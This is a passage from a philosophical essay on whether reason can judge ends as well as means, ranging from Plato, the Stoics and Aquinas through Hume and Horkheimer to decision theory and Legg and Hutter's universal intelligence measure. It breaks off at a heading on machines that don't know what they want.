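Socrates then concludes that assets are worth nothing in themselves and that only wisdom is good, which goes further than his examples allow. A carpenter's knowledge does him no good without wood, so by the same reasoning wisdom would be worth nothing in itself either. It is also unclear what this wisdom is knowledge of. A carpenter may know how to make a table without knowing whether anybody needs one. Later in the dialogue, Socrates looks for the knowledge that would direct all the rest and suggests that it is the art of ruling. But he can't say what good this art does people except that it makes them good, and he can't say what it makes them good at.

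Plato describes the clever bad man most vividly in the *Republic* (518e–519a). Men known as wicked but clever have small souls, he says, but see sharply whatever they turn towards. Because their sight serves evil, the sharper it is, the more harm they do. Aristotle would call this ability cleverness. Plato adds that these men would have seen the truth just as sharply if the weights of greed and gluttony that drag their gaze down had been cut away in childhood. On this account, a wicked man has the same mental power as a good man, but his pleasures have kept him from looking for the good and learning what it is.

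### The Stoic archer

The Stoics, whose school Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BC, followed Socrates in holding that virtue is the only good. They called everything else indifferent, including health, money and life. Yet they seem to have thought that virtue consists partly in choosing some indifferent things over others. *Stoic Values*, a modern article, treats this as one of the most puzzling parts of their position. If health is not good, it is hard to see why looking after it would be virtuous.

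Cicero's *De Finibus* presents a Stoic answer through the Roman politician Cato. He begins with newborn animals, which are attached to themselves from birth and go for whatever tends to preserve them. Adults rightly go on choosing such things because they accord with nature, but wise adults come to care more about choosing well than about what they get. To show that the Stoics don't have two supreme goods, Cato compares the wise person to someone aiming an arrow or spear at a target. In the translation that Burton (2022) quotes in *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained*, the archer must do all he can to shoot straight, and doing all he can is his ultimate aim. Hitting the target is "to be selected but not sought". Burton adds that an archer may still miss even with a well-strung bow, carefully calibrated arrows and an allowance for the wind.

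Most theories of instrumental rationality also don't count bad luck against the person choosing. If a theory judges choices by the results one could expect, an archer chose well even when a gust carries his well-aimed arrow wide. On such a theory, however, he aimed well in order to hit the target, so missing is still a loss to him. The Stoics deny that it is a loss, because they think that someone who has done everything he could already has the only thing that is good. On their view, success is neither evidence of how rational he was nor what makes being rational worthwhile.

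Plutarch, a Greek critic of the Stoics, thought it absurd that an archer should do everything he can for the sake of doing so, rather than to hit the target. A Stoic could reply that people play games in this spirit. Two friends playing table tennis fight for every point, and would have a dull evening if they didn't, but the loser doesn't think the evening was wasted. The reply works less well for a lifeboat crew rowing towards a drowning swimmer. If the swimmer dies, most people would say that something terrible has happened, however well the crew rowed. The Stoics have to say that, strictly speaking, nothing bad has happened, which few people will believe.

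Nadia resembles the Stoics' archer in doing all she can every autumn, but for a Stoic, aiming well also includes choosing targets for the right reasons. The Stoics let people prefer a good reputation to a bad one, so they could let her prefer having a card to not having one. They would object that she judges the card to be a good, which they consider false. They also listed honouring one's parents among appropriate actions, so her father's birthday weekend would have been a better target.

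### Aquinas on first principles and prudence

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle's good person gets her ends from upbringing or from reasoning. Aquinas, who adopted much of Aristotle's ethics in the thirteenth century, thinks everyone has the most general ends by nature. He calls the standing grasp of these ends *synderesis*. Its most basic principle is that good is to be done and pursued, and evil avoided.

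In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II q.47 a.6), Aquinas compares practical reasoning with proof. A mathematician reasons from principles she knows without proof to conclusions. In practical reasoning, the ends of the moral virtues take the place of the principles, and what leads to those ends takes the place of the conclusions. Synderesis, which Aquinas also calls natural reason, supplies the ends, and prudence, his name for Aristotle's practical wisdom, works out what leads to them. Reason as a whole therefore sets ends, although prudence doesn't set the ends of the virtues. This separates Aquinas from the modern view that reason only finds means.

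Nadia can't learn anything about loyalty cards from the principle that good is to be done. Aquinas gives the principle content elsewhere (I-II q.94 a.2) by listing what people naturally incline towards, including staying alive, raising children, living with others and knowing the truth. His list begins where Cato began, with self-preservation. One objection is that people may be inclined towards things they have no reason to pursue. John Finnis, a modern follower of Aquinas, replies that nobody infers that knowledge is good from a fact about human inclinations. He thinks anyone who has wondered about something and found out the answer sees that knowing is better than not knowing. He offers no further argument to someone who doesn't see it, because he thinks a first principle can't have one.

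Aquinas then argues that no sinner has complete prudence (a.13). He accepts that people call a robber "good" if he finds suitable ways to rob, but he calls this false prudence because the end is bad. A merchant or a sailor can have true but incomplete prudence, since he plans well for a good end that covers only part of life. Prudence is also incomplete in a person who deliberates and judges well about life as a whole but fails to give the command to act. Complete prudence requires deliberating, judging and commanding well with a view to the good of a whole life.

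This scheme is more useful than a flat denial that bad people are wise. Like Aristotle, Aquinas can say that the widow's financial adviser judges well but fails in the command. Nadia could have had a merchant's prudence if she had kept the card as one small project among others. But she let it take over her savings and family life, so on Aquinas's view her planning now serves something that isn't fit to be a highest end.

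Aquinas thinks that even a robber keeps synderesis, the knowledge that good is to be pursued, but that greed or habit stops him from applying it to the purse in front of him. A reasoner that only found means to the ends it was given would therefore lack knowledge that the robber has.

### *Intellectus*, *ratio* and the Vatican's view of AI

Synderesis is the practical side of *intellectus*, the direct grasp that something is true. Medieval philosophers distinguished *intellectus* from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads from one truth to another. A student uses *ratio* to follow a proof that there is no largest prime number, and *intellectus* to see that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Aquinas treats these as two ways one intelligence works. *Ratio* depends on *intellectus*, because a person who demanded a proof of every premise could never start reasoning.

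The Vatican has applied this distinction to artificial intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, objects that AI researchers understand intelligence functionally, by whether a system produces appropriate responses, regardless of how. Its example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that human intelligence, which includes both *intellectus* and *ratio*, is also an openness to the true and the good "beyond any utilitarian purpose". Human intelligence includes enjoying what is true and beautiful, listening to conscience and judging with prudence. On this account, a machine performs tasks but doesn't think, and it pursues goals that people have assigned to it.

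As an answer to the concept question, this is a reasonable proposal about what people mean by intelligence in its fullest sense. It has little force against an engineer who only wants to know what a machine can do and doesn't claim to measure delight. On the capacity question, the dicasteries write that AI can't currently replicate moral discernment, and that it remains confined to a "logical-mathematical framework" because it lacks a body and a life history. The word "currently" leaves room for change. Even if a machine's physical workings were entirely mathematical, its answers to moral questions might be as good as a thoughtful person's. The dicasteries would say that such a machine still lacked a relationship with truth and goodness, but performance on tasks could not settle whether it did.

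The argument that *ratio* needs starting points doesn't settle it either. A program that ranks outcomes by a fixed formula also has a starting point that it didn't derive from anything. Aquinas also needs the claim that people see that their first principles are true, whereas the program merely has its formula. That claim may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the fact that reasoning has to start somewhere.

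The Vatican has returned to the subject several times. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) addresses the challenge of transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that look forward to people overcoming or leaving behind human nature. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) discusses AI as part of the Church's social teaching, alongside work, truth and war. In October 2026, he told a meeting of AI scientists that "machines are tools, not persons" and that people must never delegate certain decisions, as Catholic Culture reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

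### What would help Nadia?

Plato would think Nadia lacks knowledge of her own good, and would try to show her what it is. A Stoic might let her keep trying for the card, within reason, but would teach her not to mind whether she got it. Aquinas would think she already knows that good is to be pursued, so he would start there and ask why she stopped applying that principle to her weekends.

Each view is open to a different objection. If there are no facts about what is good for Nadia beyond what she would want when fully informed, Plato has nothing to teach her. The Stoics are wrong if outcomes matter, as they seem to for the lifeboat crew. Aquinas relies on principles that everyone grasps, but the more likely everyone is to grasp a principle, the less it tends to help with particular matters such as loyalty cards. Plato and the Stoics also disagree about success. Plato ties reason to success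 by redefining success as getting what one really wants, which he thinks a wise person does. The Stoics think a wise person loses nothing even if she misses every target she aims at.

### Does everyone who wants something see good in it?

The guise of the good is the thesis that whoever desires or intends something sees it as good in some way. Aquinas holds it explicitly, and says that the will can pursue something that isn't good so long as the person takes it to be good (I-II q.8 a.1). Socrates relies on a similar idea when he says that even a tyrant kills for the sake of some good. The Stoics hold a close variant, that people act only when they accept an impression that some act is appropriate. A Stoic sage thinks he is right to choose health, even though he doesn't think health is good.

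The thesis allows for weakness of will. A man on a diet who eats a slice of cake may think he shouldn't, but he still sees something good in the cake. The thesis is about how people see what they want, whereas moral internalism is about whether their moral judgements move them. If the thesis is true, anyone with an end, unlike an alarm clock set to a time, has some view of what is good about that end, and the view could be mistaken.

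Michael Stocker attacked this picture in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He describes a politician who worked for years to relieve suffering abroad and now cares only about his family and friends. The man still sees how much good he could do, but he no longer wants to. This case is believable, but it doesn't refute the thesis that people see good in what they want, because the thesis doesn't claim that they want everything they see as good. Stocker's other cases are harder to answer. He points out that people who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want to hurt someone, sometimes themselves, and that the harm itself attracts them. A man who tears up his ex-wife's photographs may not think this will do anyone any good, including him.

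David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), argues that the thesis confuses regarding an outcome as something to bring about with regarding it as good. Wanting an outcome means regarding it as something to bring about, just as believing something means regarding it as true, and one can want an outcome without regarding it as good. Velleman thinks philosophers make people out to be far too earnest and forget that people also act out of silliness, despair and spite. His best-known example is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my good". Velleman says that Satan wants evil because it is bad, and that a Satan who loyally pursued it in the mistaken belief that it was good would be rather sappy.

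Anscombe had already discussed Satan in *Intention* (1957), along with a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. Anscombe thinks people would not understand him. They would ask whether the mud is a symbol of something, whether he enjoys the smell, or whether he would like to have something to call his own. Any of these answers would help, because each describes the mud as desirable in some respect. If he rejected them all, they would doubt that he wanted the mud in any ordinary sense. Satan can meet Anscombe's demand to say what is good about the thing he wants, because he can answer that by choosing evil he keeps his will free and submits to nobody.

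Defenders can deal with the angry man in a similar way. He may see tearing up the photographs as getting even, or as proof that she no longer has a hold on him. He may also judge that tearing them up is a bad idea, but Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Appearances of the Good* (2007) that it can still appear good to him. On this account, a desire is an appearance that something is good, and an appearance can survive the judgement that it is false, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

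These replies are plausible for most cases of anger, but they make the thesis easier to defend by weakening it. If getting even, feeling free or enjoying the sound of breaking glass all count as seeing some good in an act, the thesis excludes very little. Defenders must also avoid arguing that a man sees good in something merely because he wants it, since that would make the thesis true by definition. Anscombe avoids this by describing what would count as a counterexample, namely a person who wants something and can find nothing to say for it, but whom other people still understand. Someone who checks a door for the ninth time, knowing that it is locked, may come close. He can say that checking relieves his anxiety, but he might also say that it no longer does.

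Nadia just wants to have the card, so Anscombe would question her as she questions the man who wants a saucer of mud. Perhaps Nadia likes it when the staff at the desk greet her by name, or perhaps the card reminds her of the years when her firm sent her everywhere. Her friends could then challenge that reason, for instance by asking whether a greeting is worth her savings. If she can find nothing to say for the card, Anscombe would doubt that she wants it in the way people usually want things, even though she could still book the flights just as efficiently.

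## How did reason come to be seen as the servant of desire?

Anscombe doubts that anyone can want a thing without seeing some good in it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have agreed, but only because he thought that people call a thing good when they want it. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he writes that each person calls what he desires "good" and what he hates "evil", and that nothing is good or evil in itself. Any common standard has to come from a ruler or from a judge people have agreed on. On this view, Nadia's friends can tell her that they wouldn't want the card, but not that she is wrong to call it good.

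### Hobbes's scouts

Hobbes supports his view that good is relative to desire by pointing out that people's bodies keep changing, so the same thing doesn't always attract the same person and is even less likely to attract everyone. This is true, but it doesn't show that good is relative to desire. People's tastes in food also vary and change, and some diets are still healthier than others.

He also denies that there is a greatest good or final aim of the kind "the old moral philosophers" wrote about. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, he describes happiness as getting one desired thing after another. A person with no desires left, he says, could no more live than a person whose senses had stopped. People also want to be sure of satisfying their future desires, so they keep seeking more power. Even those who would be content with a little do this, because they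 can't protect what they have without getting more. A king who has made himself safe at home and abroad starts to want fame, comfort or flattery.

This describes many people well, but it is a weak objection to Aristotle. Hobbes attacks the idea of a satisfied mind at rest, whereas Aristotle thought happiness was an activity that lasts a whole life. A woman who teaches the violin for forty years is never finished, and Aristotle could still say she had the chief good.

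Hobbes also rejects the medieval definition of the will as rational appetite. He argues that if it were correct, nobody could voluntarily act against reason, and people plainly do. He defines the will as the last desire or aversion a person has before acting. Deliberation, in his view, is just the series of hopes and fears that comes before it, so animals deliberate too. Aquinas could answer that the will needs only something that seems good, as cake does to a man on a diet.

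For Hobbes, the job of reasoning is to look ahead. He writes in *Of the Virtues Commonly Called Intellectual, and Their Contrary Defects* that thoughts are to the desires "as scouts, and spies", because they range about and find the way to what a person wants. The best deliberator is whoever foresees the most consequences. Prudence means noticing, usually from long experience, what would serve a plan, and Hobbes thinks a farmer has more of it in running his own house than a royal adviser has in running somebody else's. He calls prudence that uses dishonest means "craft", and he looks down on people who practise it because he thinks they are timid, not because they have failed to see which ends are good.

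Hobbes even makes intelligence depend on desire. He thinks someone who doesn't much want power, riches, knowledge or honour can't have much imagination or judgement, because nothing keeps his thoughts moving or holds them on course. He argues that differences in passions must explain differences in wits. If the brain or the sense organs were responsible, he reasons, people would differ just as much in sight and hearing. The argument is poor, because brains might vary more than eyes do. But if he is right that thinking needs a strong desire, it doesn't follow that the desire has to be for anything good. Nadia's wish for the card, for example, has kept her studying fare rules for years.

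One part of *Leviathan* fits this view less well. Hobbes calls a law of nature a rule "found out by reason" that forbids a man to do what would destroy his life, and the first such law is to seek peace. Reason seems to rule out an end here. Hobbes probably assumes that people want to survive, since he says that self-preservation is usually their main aim. Peace is then a means to survival, and reason still serves desire. But he would have trouble explaining why someone who preferred to die should heed the rule.

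### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues for a similar picture more carefully. Philosophers had long praised people for letting reason win its battle with passion. Hume, who counts desires and aversions as passions along with emotions such as anger, tries to show that there is no such battle:

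1. All reasoning is either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about matters of fact, chiefly what causes what.
2. Mathematical reasoning alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what he can pay with the total.
3. Reasoning about causes alone moves nobody either. If a person cares about neither a cause nor its effect, finding out that they are connected gives him no motive.
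4. So reason alone never produces an act of will.
5. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back a passion, and reason has no impulse of its own to supply.
6. So reason can't oppose a passion.

Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argues that reason and passion only seem to conflict, because some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A mother who badly wants to shout at her son's teacher, but doesn't, may think reason stopped her, whereas Hume would credit her steady concern for the boy.

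Hume then argues that passions can't conflict with reason, because conflicting with reason means misrepresenting something, and passions don't represent anything. A belief represents the world and is false if the world is different. But a man's anger, Hume says, no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

People do call passions unreasonable, and Hume allows this in two cases. A passion may depend on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a child is afraid of a monster under the bed. Or a person may choose means that won't work because he is wrong about causes and effects. Even then, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable. If there is no false belief, Hume says, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, to accept total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort,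 or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good.

Nadia may be doing the last of these, since she knows how little the card will bring her. Hume might think her ridiculous, but he would not say she reasons badly.

### Does it follow that no end is unreasonable?

Hume's first argument is about what reason can cause. Even if it is sound, reason might still be able to find fault with an end without being able to change it. For example, a man might work out that his lifelong grudge is unreasonable and go on feeling it as strongly as before. To show that no end is unreasonable, Hume needs the second argument as well.

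But that argument assumes that only something false can be contrary to reason, and even a true belief can be unreasonable. Suppose a man believes that his train will be late because his horoscope warned him about delays, and it is late. His belief was true but unreasonable because of how he arrived at it, and people arrive at ends in better and worse ways too. Intentions can also conflict without being false, as when someone intends both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film when there is time for only one.

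The claim that passions refer to nothing is also hard to believe. A woman who is angry with her brother for selling their mother's piano is angry about the sale, whereas thirst isn't about anything. Hume's defenders can give up this claim and make the much more plausible one that desires, unlike beliefs, don't aim to get anything right. A wish to own a piano, for example, isn't mistaken just because one doesn't own one. But people who accept the guise of the good deny even this weaker claim.

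Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, objects to the first premise as well. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will ask why it can't be a third kind, alongside mathematics and reasoning about facts. Hume's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade people who don't already agree with him, though that doesn't show that these people are right or that any end is unreasonable.

### Was Hume a Humean?

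Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that practical reasoning consists only of finding means to ends one already has. Millgram argues that Hume himself held a more extreme view, that there is no practical reasoning at all. If reason can't produce or oppose any passion, then it can't produce or oppose a desire for the means. Millgram imagines that he wants a persimmon, works out that he can get one from the top of the refrigerator, and has no desire to fetch it, although he doesn't want anything else more. Humeans would call this irrational, but on Millgram's reading Hume would not, because it involves no mistake about the facts. Most people do come to want the means to their ends, but only because human psychology happens to work that way.

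Hume says that people can choose means that are insufficient for their ends, but his example is of someone who is wrong about what will work. He never says that a person who knows what will work and doesn't do it is unreasonable.

Millgram traces Hume's position to Hume's theory of thought. Hume took ideas to be rather like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Changing a picture changes what it represents, so Hume could distinguish believing in a golden mountain from imagining one only by how vivid the picture was. This couldn't account for wanting a golden mountain, since making a belief more vivid doesn't turn it into a desire. So Hume had to say that desires aren't pictures and that they give reasoning nothing to work on. Philosophers today reject this theory of thought, and Millgram warns that they can't keep the argument without it. Hume later admitted that ideas differ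 in more than vividness. His second *Enquiry*, on morals, leaves out the arguments that Millgram thinks relied on the old view and includes another that sounds instrumentalist.

Other scholars disagree about the *Treatise* too. Radcliffe, in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, argues that Hume does have an instrumentalist theory, on which people use reason to find the means to ends that something else has fixed. *Hume and practical reason* rejects the sceptical reading for starting from Kantian assumptions about what practical reason is for. On its reading, Hume thinks people reason practically when they discuss and evaluate character and moral values together. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, finds the sceptical view in the text but can't believe Hume took it seriously. Millgram seems right about the passage itself, because if its arguments work against reasoning about ends,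 they work equally well against reasoning about means.

Modern Humeans agree with Hume that no final end is unreasonable in itself, but they add that people ought to take the means to their ends. They can't defend this addition with Hume's argument. If a desire can't be unreasonable because it can't be false, then a lack of desire for the means can't be unreasonable either. Korsgaard, drawing on Kant, uses this difficulty to object to the whole instrumental view. On Millgram's reading, Hume wouldn't call an agent who pursues her ends flawlessly fully rational, because he thinks actions and desires are never rational or irrational.

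### Weber and Horkheimer

The German sociologist Max Weber was more interested in the different ways people act than in whether reason can move them. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he distinguishes two kinds of rational action. An action is instrumentally rational if the person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. It is value-rational if she acts from a conscious belief that the action is worthwhile in itself, whether or not it succeeds. A newspaper editor who prints a correction to keep her readers' trust is being instrumentally rational. She is being value-rational if she prints it because she thinks she must be honest, even though she expects to lose her job.

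Even so, Weber didn't think reason could tell people what to value. He calls the editor's second action rational because she knows what she stands for and acts on it consistently, which a fanatic could also do. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber says that a scholar can tell people what they will have to give up to pursue their aims and which basic commitments those aims imply, but can't choose between the commitments for them.

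Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of social theorists, thought that Weber had given up too much. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) says that an ordinary man asked what reason is will hesitate, then answer that reasonable things are useful. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason, which fits means to ends and takes the ends more or less for granted. Plato, Aristotle and the medieval philosophers believed in objective reason, an order in the world itself that included people and their aims. They judged how reasonable a person's life was by how well it fitted that order, and they saw subjective reason as only a small part of the whole.

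Horkheimer thinks reason's own success partly caused the change. People used reason to get rid of myths, and eventually came to see the idea of an objectively good aim as another myth. In *The End of Reason*, he notes that John Locke, in the seventeenth century, still listed "the final cause" among the meanings of "reason". By Horkheimer's time people had dropped that meaning and kept the others, which he says were as indispensable in modern war as they had always been in business.

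Horkheimer argues that people who think of reason in this way can't use it to criticise any end. They can compare two aims only if both serve some third aim. To say that justice is better than injustice then makes no more sense than to say that an egg is better than milk. If a powerful group finds that a dictatorship would suit it, the only rational objection anyone can offer is that the plan might endanger the group's own interests. Horkheimer also criticises Bertrand Russell, who denied that ethical judgements are true or false but insisted that he would go on seeing horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer says that, to be consistent, Russell would have to admit that no action is horrible.

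### Can one end be used to criticise another?

Instrumentalists can reply that people often criticise some of their ends by appealing to others. Suppose a father wants his daughter to become a concert pianist and also wants her to be happy. He notices that she cries before every lesson and begins to think that the piano was a bad idea. He can reach this conclusion without a third aim that both wishes serve. Later he might question his wish for her happiness too, if he came to think that he was protecting her from everything difficult. He can question any of his ends in this way, though not all at once. This fits Hume's view that only a passion can oppose another passion.

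The reply also helps with the dictators, who may want their children to grow up safe, or want the respect of people they would have to imprison. Everyone else has plenty of ends that give them reason to resist them. Russell can also defend his horror at cruelty. It may depend on what he cares about without being a mistake, just as grief for a friend depends on having loved him without the loss being an illusion.

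But how much someone can criticise depends on which other ends she has. If the members of the ruling group care only about power, and they are safe, the instrumentalist can tell them nothing they would count as a reason. Nadia's friends could remind her that she was sorry to miss her father's birthday, but she has already taken that into account. Horkheimer is right that some ends escape this kind of criticism, but he doesn't show that there is an objective order that would do better. He mostly tells us how bad it is to stop believing in one, and a belief can be useful to a democracy without being true. He also admits that reason has never really directed society.

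If the father gives up whichever desire is weaker, he is just acting on the stronger one, and it seems odd to say that he has criticised anything. He might answer that he is trying to get as much as possible of what he cares about overall. To do that, he needs a way to compare all his ends, and decision theorists try to provide one with the utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by preference.

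### Simon's hired gun

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, also helped to found artificial intelligence. In the late 1950s he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. A user gave it a starting point, a goal and a list of permitted operations. The program compared the starting point with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce a difference between them. If it couldn't yet carry out that operation, it set a subgoal of making it possible. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The school is some distance away, so he needs his car, but the car won't start without a new battery, so he has to call a repair shop. The program could adopt and abandon subgoals like these, but it had no way to reject the goal the user gave it.

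In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Simon takes much the same view of human reason, comparing it to a hired gun that will work for any goal, good or bad. He argues that reasoning can't start without premises, and that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises only about what is the case. So at least some of a person's ends must come from outside reasoning.

Aquinas would accept nearly all of this, though he believed people could see that their starting points were true. Reasoning about facts also needs unproved premises, and few people conclude that one set of premises is as good as another. To show that reason will serve any end equally well, Simon also has to show that first ends can't be right or wrong, which doesn't follow from the need for premises.

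Simon is more original on what people can manage. He had argued since the 1950s that they can't foresee every consequence or compare every option, so they look until they find something good enough. They also can't keep all their ends in mind at once, and usually act on the ones that have their attention. A town council choosing a school site the week after a road accident may think only about traffic. Some members may not remember until building has started that they also care about cost and how far small children will have to walk.

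## How do decision theory and AI define intelligence by goals?

A utility function would give a number to every outcome facing the father torn between his daughter's piano career and her happiness, perhaps 8 if she is a happy amateur and 5 if she is a miserable soloist. He could then aim for the outcome with the highest number. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit a scale like this if they meet four conditions.

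### What the theorem proves

The conditions are about preferences between gambles. A gamble offers outcomes with various probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome.

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of chances of A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
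4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to a gamble with the same chance of B, as long as the two gambles are otherwise the same.

If her preferences meet all four, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. She doesn't need to calculate anything. The numbers describe her preferences, so they can't explain why she has them.

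Suppose an agent must choose between an 80% chance of getting 10 units of something, and otherwise nothing, and a guaranteed 7 units. If its utility equals the number of units, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the sure thing 7, so it gambles. A second agent's utility is the square root of the number of units, so each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. For this agent, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53 and the sure thing 2.65, so it takes the 7 units. Both agents are rational by decision theory's standard. The calculations would be the same whether the units were years of life, loyalty points or insects with their wings pulled off.

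Independence, which implies that a part common to both options shouldn't affect the choice, is the condition people most often reject. The French economist Maurice Allais pointed out that many people would rather have a million for certain than a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices. The only difference between the two pairs is that an 89% chance of a million, common to both options in the first pair, becomes an 89% chance of nothing in the second, so independence requires the same preference in each. Some philosophers think these people are irrational, while others think it is reasonable to care about certainty.

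### The money pump

The best-known argument for consistent preferences is that people without them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Tom prefers a flat by the park to one by the station, the station flat to one by the river, and the river flat to the one by the park. He owns the river flat. A dealer offers him the station flat in exchange for his own and £100, and Tom accepts. He then pays another £100 to swap the station flat for the park flat, and £100 more to swap that for the river flat. He now owns the flat he started with and has £300 less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

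Tom could avoid losing money, without changing his preferences, by thinking ahead and refusing the first trade. Defenders of the argument have designed trades that exploit even people who think ahead, but these need further assumptions about how such people expect to choose later. The argument also works less well for completeness. A woman who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music can avoid losing money by never swapping an option for one she likes less than something she has already given up.

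Even where the money pump argument works against Tom, it relies on his wanting to keep his £300. It doesn't show which of his three preferences he should drop. It also gives no grounds for criticising someone whose preferences are consistent but horrible or silly. Nadia pays every autumn to fly somewhere and come straight home, but she isn't being money-pumped, because she ends up with the card she wanted.

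Decision theorists have a standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, but none for changing utilities. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Vassend, who finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected even the possibility of changing utilities, since nothing in the formal theory rules it out. Expected utility theory therefore allows people to revise their ends but gives no guidance on how to do so.

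### Legg and Hutter's measure

Consistent preferences don't make anyone intelligent. A person could rank every possible dinner consistently and still be unable to work out how to cook one. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered more than 70 definitions of intelligence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), many of which mention success in reaching goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed what they took to be the essence of these definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

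To turn this into mathematics, they imagine an agent that acts on an environment and gets back observations and a reward. They chose rewards because a tester can't explain a task to every agent, just as a trainer can't tell a dog in words to roll over but can give it a biscuit when it does. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. In one environment it might be winning at chess, in another guessing how a coin will land. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

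Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter want to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should say that 10 comes next, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

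Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler one and 1.0 in the other scores about 0.081. The second agent earns more total reward but scores lower because it does worse in the simpler environment, which has more weight.

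The measure gives plausible results for some familiar cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it performs badly at everything except chess, and even a simple program that learns a little from its rewards scores higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and none can calculate K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness acknowledge that the measure can't evaluate real systems directly and try to approximate it.

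An agent earns no credit in the formula for choosing its ends well. If one environment rewards the agent for pulling a child out of a river, and another, equally complex, rewards it for pushing the child in, success in either adds the same amount to its score. An agent that refused the second task because it saw that the task was wrong would score lower. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but add that its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference.

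The measure gives credit for judging ends only where doing so happens to earn reward. Some of the environments must contain an examiner who rewards good judgement about ends, but others contain an examiner who rewards the opposite answers, and these may be only a few bits more complex. In both cases, the agent gets credit for finding out what the examiner likes.

### Which computer?

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on an idealised computer called the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. It matters here because Legg and Hutter put the complexity in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Even small changes can reverse a ranking. If another machine gave the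 two environments above complexities of 5 and 3 instead of 3 and 5, the first agent would score 0.053 and the second 0.138.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how heavily an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one environment, the agent's first move decides everything: one move leads to full reward forever, and the others lead to none. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so any agent that makes the rewarded move scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, however capable it is elsewhere. They prove that for every computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and that some machine gives AIXI a very low score. They conclude that the score is subjective.

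These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter agree, and most people would say the measure should use a natural one. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose one. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily others could simulate them, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard machine.

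Other critics object to the weighting regardless of which machine is chosen. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. These objections don't directly concern ends, but they show that the formula can't determine which problems count most, so whoever applies the measure must decide that first.

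### Machines that don't know what they want

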